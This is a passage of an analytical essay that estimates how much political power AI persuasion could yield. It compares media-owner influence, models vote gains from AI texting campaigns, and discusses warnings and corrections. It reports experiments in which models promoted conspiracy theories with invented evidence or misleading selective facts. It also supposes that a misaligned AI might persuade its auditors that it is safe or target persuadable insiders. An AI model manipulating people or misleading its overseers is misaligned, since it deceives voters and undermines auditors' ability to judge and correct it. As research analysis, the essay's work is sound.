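Control over topics also helps because it makes persuasion less obvious. A campaign advertisement has to make a case for a candidate, so viewers know that someone is trying to persuade them, but a news channel can report crime every night without mentioning the election. On X, much of the effect came through accounts that people chose to follow, so users may have felt that they were pursuing their own interests. Companies that run popular AI assistants could have similar control over what people hear.

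### Did the owners know what they were doing?

Murdoch could reasonably have guessed that a conservative channel would help Republicans, but he could hardly have known how many votes it would win them in 2000. DellaVigna and Kaplan had voting records from thousands of towns and at first found no effect. Years later, Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that the effect was "larger than we expected".

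Fox's slant may still have been deliberate. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that the channel would have attracted the most viewers with much more centrist coverage. Murdoch may have given up some viewers for political influence, or misjudged what they wanted.

The political effect on X might not have been planned. The experiment took place after Elon Musk bought the company but about a year before he publicly endorsed Trump, and an earlier study had found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that ranking posts by how much users react to them pushes partisan and hostile posts higher. A platform can therefore shift opinion even if its owner is only trying to keep people scrolling. But the owner, unlike a television owner, can also privately test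 on millions of users which way a change moves their opinions.

The largest effects on votes in these studies were in Germany and Russia, where control of the media came with political power and helped those in office stay there, rather than helping outsiders take power. The Nazis became Germany's largest party in July 1932, while radio news still leaned against them, and gained control of the radio only after Hitler became chancellor. The Russian government already ran the other national channels, and NTV's effect shows how much support that control may have protected.

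Fox News is the clearest case of an outlet that first built an audience and then helped change who governed. But the presidency went to Bush, and Murdoch got only whatever influence he had with the new administration. Murdoch had needed four years to bring the channel to about a third of American households, and it may have decided the 2000 election only because the vote was nearly tied.

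## Whether changed opinions add up to power

To estimate how many votes a persuader can win, we can multiply four quantities and subtract a fifth:

votes gained = people contacted × share who engage × effect × retention − votes opponents win back

Suppose a campaign texts one million people, 1.7 percent of them reply and talk with an AI, and the AI wins the votes of 12.9 percent of those who reply. The campaign gains about 2,190 votes. If 14 percent of the effect remains by election day, as it did at the ten-month follow-up in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the campaign keeps about 310 of those votes.

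The 1.7 percent comes from Tadepalli's account of a single campaign, but other campaigns had similar reply rates. In Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the group behind the chatbot says it texted 1.1 million people and more than 10,000 responded, or about 0.9 percent. CMOtech cites vendors' figures showing a 2 percent reply rate for a campaign that sent nearly 71,000 texts. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Marty Santalucia, whose firm sells AI texting, said that 5 to 10 percent of people respond, but also that 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1 percent. Both figures could be true if the firm texts the same people several times.

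| Share who engage | Conversations per million people texted | Votes gained at once | Votes left at 14% retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 9,000 | 1,160 | 160 |
| 1.7% | 17,000 | 2,190 | 310 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 12,900 | 1,800 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 129,000 | 18,000 |

Engagement has the most room to grow. Raising it from 1.7 to 100 percent would multiply the votes by 59, while preventing all decay would multiply them by seven. Doubling the AI's persuasive effect would be a remarkable technical achievement, but it would only double the votes. However, no campaign can get everyone to reply, and people who ignore texts may be harder to persuade than people who answer them.

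Even the row for 1.7 percent overstates the likely gain. The 12.9 points are the average change in agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, while conversations about Harris and Trump moved support by only two or three points. Also, only 10 to 20 percent of the people who respond exchange ten or more texts, according to Santalucia. If 15 percent of the 17,000 have a conversation that long and 2.5 percent of those change their vote, the campaign gains 64 votes from a million people, before any of the effect fades.

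### Close races and good timing

A few hundred votes can still be enough. Each voter who switches sides moves the margin by two, so 269 switches would have reversed the result in Florida in 2000. The table shows how many people a campaign would have had to text to reverse four close results in presidential elections, using the generous assumptions of 1.7 percent engagement and a 12.9 percent effect:

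| State and year | Winning margin (votes) | Switches needed | People to text, no decay | People to text, 14% retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 2000 | 537 | 269 | 120,000 | 880,000 |
| New Hampshire, 2016 | 2,736 | 1,369 | 620,000 | 4.5 million |
| Michigan, 2016 | 10,704 | 5,353 | 2.4 million | 17 million |
| Georgia, 2020 | 11,779 | 5,890 | 2.7 million | 19 million |

Without decay, a well-funded campaign could have texted enough people in each of these states. With ten months of decay, it would have had to text more people in New Hampshire, Michigan and Georgia than live there. On the stricter estimate of 64 votes per million, it could have texted enough people only in Florida.

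A campaign can avoid most of the decay by waiting until just before the vote to persuade people, so that the effect has little time to fade. The organisers of the Wisconsin chatbot decided to use it less than two months before the vote, and one of its texts invited people to ask questions before they went to the polls "on Tuesday".

Waiting until just before a decision to persuade people works only if the persuader knows when the decision will be made, and a leader facing a sudden crisis does not. Early voting also spreads an election over several weeks. A campaign that leaves all its persuasion to the last few days has no time to fix a chatbot that puts voters off, and its rivals will probably be texting the same people that week.

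### What opponents win back

If a rival campaign texts another million people with an equally persuasive AI, it also gains about 2,190 votes, and the two gains cancel. This happens even if no voter hears from both sides and the rival never answers the first campaign's arguments, because an election adds everyone's votes together.

Undoing a false belief is harder because the correction has to reach the people who hold it, but it can work very well when it does. In an experiment by Costello and colleagues, an AI argued for a conspiracy theory and raised participants' belief in it by 13.6 points out of 100. The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them and had a second AI rebut its false claims. This lowered belief by 19.2 points, to well below where it had started. In a later experiment, one participant's confidence that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour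 rose from 49 to 99 percent, then fell to 10 percent after the correction.

A campaign can't count on corrections like those, which came immediately, reached everyone and included an admission of deceit. Suppose an AI misleads the 17,000 people who answered its texts, and a rival sends corrections to the same million people. If 1.7 percent reply again, and replying to one side is unrelated to replying to the other, the correction reaches 289 of the 17,000. The average belief among the 17,000 falls by about a third of a point. The true overlap is probably larger, since some people answer texts more readily than others, but most of the people the AI misled would never see the correction.

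People may correct some false claims themselves when they talk to one another. In the same research, arguing against a conspiracy theory raised the share of participants willing to post against it by 22.2 percentage points, while arguing for one raised the share willing to post in support by at most about nine. Costello and colleagues suggest that the side arguing against a conspiracy theory could therefore win a contest between chatbots even if both were equally good at changing private beliefs. But the research used mock posts, and the facts in political arguments are rarely as one-sided as they are about chemtrails. People who would be embarrassed to post in support of a conspiracy theory may not be embarrassed to share a misleading claim about a tax.

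### Warnings and resistance

A warning can also make chatbots less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short one on 3,208 Americans who then talked with an AI about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions. The warning was that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. It reduced the change in people's views by 48 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 37 to 60 percent), or about two points out of 100.

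Adding to the warning which side the AI would take made no detectable difference, and the warnings did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI. That makes them more practical, because a company might refuse to show a warning that drove users away. But participants read the warning just before the conversation and gave their final opinions just after, so Orchinik and Rand did not test whether people would still be on guard months later.

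A warning may also work less well on some subjects. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that telling people an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the AI's effect on their belief in conspiracy theories. This may be because strong evidence about a factual question remains strong even when the presenter has an agenda, while a one-sided case for a housing policy looks weaker once readers suspect it leaves something out.

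Simply labelling a message as AI-made does much less. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. The effect seems to come from learning that the chatbot has a goal, which people could see from the card in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*.

North Dakota and California require campaigns to say in their first message if a voter is talking to a virtual assistant, according to NPR. This tells voters that they are talking to an AI, but not what the AI is meant to do.

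Such a label might still reduce a chatbot's influence by making people less willing to answer. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found the penalties for AI and for persuasion by asking people to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with had contacted them. Imagining a text is different from getting one, but the result suggests that people often start resisting before the conversation begins.

If AI makes texting cheaper and competing campaigns all send more, reply rates may fall for all of them. Jessica Alter, whose nonprofit helps Democrats with digital campaigning, said that texting worked until campaigns overused it. One woman in Cleveland told NPR that she got up to five political texts a day and felt "super, super annoyed". A campaign loses as many votes when its reply rate halves as when a warning halves the AI's effect.

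### When one side has the better system

Gains cancel only if both campaigns can make them. If a rival's AI is three-quarters as persuasive and reaches as many people, the campaign with the more persuasive AI still gains about 550 votes per million people texted. If the rival doesn't use AI and has nothing else as effective, the campaign keeps all 2,190 votes.

Republicans adopted AI faster than Democrats before the 2026 midterms. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republican strategists were using it to simulate voters' reactions to events and to scan social media for changes in opinion, while many Democratic operatives worried about privacy. Eric Wilson, who trains Republican strategists to use AI, told NPR that debates about AI's environmental impact and its effect on unions may hold Democrats back. But this gap came from reluctance, and Democrats could buy much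 the same tools. The group that used the chatbot in Wisconsin supported the liberal candidate. Such an advantage might decide one election but is unlikely to last for many, because the other party can remove it by deciding to use the tools.

The companies that supply the models could have a more durable advantage, because they decide what their models will argue for. Costello and colleagues told four models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro tried to promote the theories in 88 to 97 percent of conversations. GPT-5.2 tried in only 21 percent. In most of the others it argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points on average, the opposite of what a customer paying for persuasion would have wanted.

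Making a model refuse to spread conspiracy theories is a good use of this control, but a company could use the same methods to make its model argue well for one party and badly for another. David Rand told Futurism that if AI companies "put a thumb on the scale", they could meaningfully change people's minds. The cognitive scientist Stephan Lewandowsky asked in Scientific American how anyone could detect that a company had designed a model with an antidemocratic ideology in mind.

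Fact-checking would not be enough to find this kind of bias, because a conversation can mislead even when each sentence in it is accurate. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it could still raise belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, partly by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Testers would have to ask the model to argue for both sides many times and compare how well it does.

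A campaign that one supplier refuses can go to another or run a freely available model itself. Anyone GPT-5.2 refused, for example, could have used Grok. Supplier control therefore matters less for campaigns than for ordinary users, who ask the assistant they already have and may never learn what another would have told them. If most people used the same assistant, its owner would control something like the one-sided exposure that made radio and television so influential in Germany and Russia.

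### Persuading a few people

All of this assumes that the persuader needs votes. But someone might gain more power by persuading a president, a general or a few members of a company's board than by persuading a million voters. An AI that advises such a person can already reach them, and reach is the largest obstacle in the calculation for text messages.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* mentions that the people who audit AI systems are a small group, but persuading them would matter a great deal. An AI with goals its makers didn't intend might try to persuade its auditors that it is safe. Auditors can't ignore the AI the way voters ignore a text, because their job includes examining what it writes.

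Research on mass persuasion shows that AI can argue well enough to change the minds of people who know something about a subject. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew relatively more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Costello and colleagues found that more educated people were only modestly harder to move. Being clever and well informed is therefore probably not a complete defence against AI persuasion.

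An average over many strangers is a poor guide to how one person will respond. Suppose each of 17,000 people has an independent 12.9 percent chance of switching. The total will almost certainly be between 2,100 and 2,300, so a campaign that knows the average can predict its gain well. But someone trying to persuade a single official with the same chance can predict only that the official will most likely not switch.

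People also differ in how easily an AI can persuade them. Costello and colleagues compared people's beliefs after an AI argued for a theory with their beliefs after it argued against one. The estimated gap was 39 points among the most easily persuaded quarter of participants and 18 points among the least easily persuaded quarter. People who trusted AI were more easily persuaded, while frequent users of AI were less so. Political views and age made no reliable difference. A persuader might use these patterns to choose a target, but has no such choice when the plan depends on a specific person, such as a particular general.

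In the first of those experiments, 7 percent of the people who heard an AI argue for a conspiracy theory moved at least 40 points towards it. If a persuader needs to move at least one of ten people that far, the chance of success is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52 percent. If it needs to move three particular people that far, the chance is 0.07³, or about one in 2,900. Both figures assume that people respond independently. Three auditors who rely on the same test results might all be persuaded by the same argument, which would make the second figure far too low.

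The participants had also chosen theories they were unsure about, had nothing to lose and talked with the AI only briefly. An official may be harder to persuade, with firm views, a career at stake and advisers paid to find the flaws in an argument. But the official may also talk with the same AI every day for years, and an AI that can offer useful help or favours doesn't have to rely on argument alone. The average effect on strangers doesn't show which of these differences matters more.

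Better evidence would come from experiments in which experts make consequential decisions after working for weeks with an AI, which for some of them would secretly argue for the wrong choice. Researchers would have trouble recruiting enough ministers or generals for a reliable average, so they would probably have to study people in similar but less powerful jobs.

### Winning a vote and keeping power

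A vote can turn a brief change of opinion into years of authority. Chris Taylor's victory in Wisconsin gave her a ten-year seat on the state supreme court and gave liberals a 5–2 majority. She won easily, so the chatbot probably wasn't decisive. But if it had been, she would have kept the seat even if the voters it persuaded had changed their minds a month later, because they couldn't take back their votes.

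Keeping power through elections requires winning repeatedly. If an extra half-point of the vote raises a party's chance of winning an even race from 50 to 60 percent, its chance of winning five such races in a row rises from 3 to 8 percent. It would still have a 92 percent chance of losing at least once. Each loss gives its opponents a chance to undo what it has done and to copy whatever gave it the advantage.

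Persuading a few insiders has a similar weakness. A general can change their mind, and a minister can lose their job to someone who has never spoken to the AI. The persuader would have to win over each successor, or use the first success to gain something that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as money, legal authority or control of computers.

Someone who wins office can also use it to make the next election less fair, for example by replacing judges, arresting rivals or taking over broadcasters, as the Nazis did with German radio. A small persuasive advantage could therefore matter a great deal if it decided the election that put such a person in office. Lasting control would still depend on judges, soldiers and officials going along with those steps, and experiments on text messages or chatbots can't predict whether they would.
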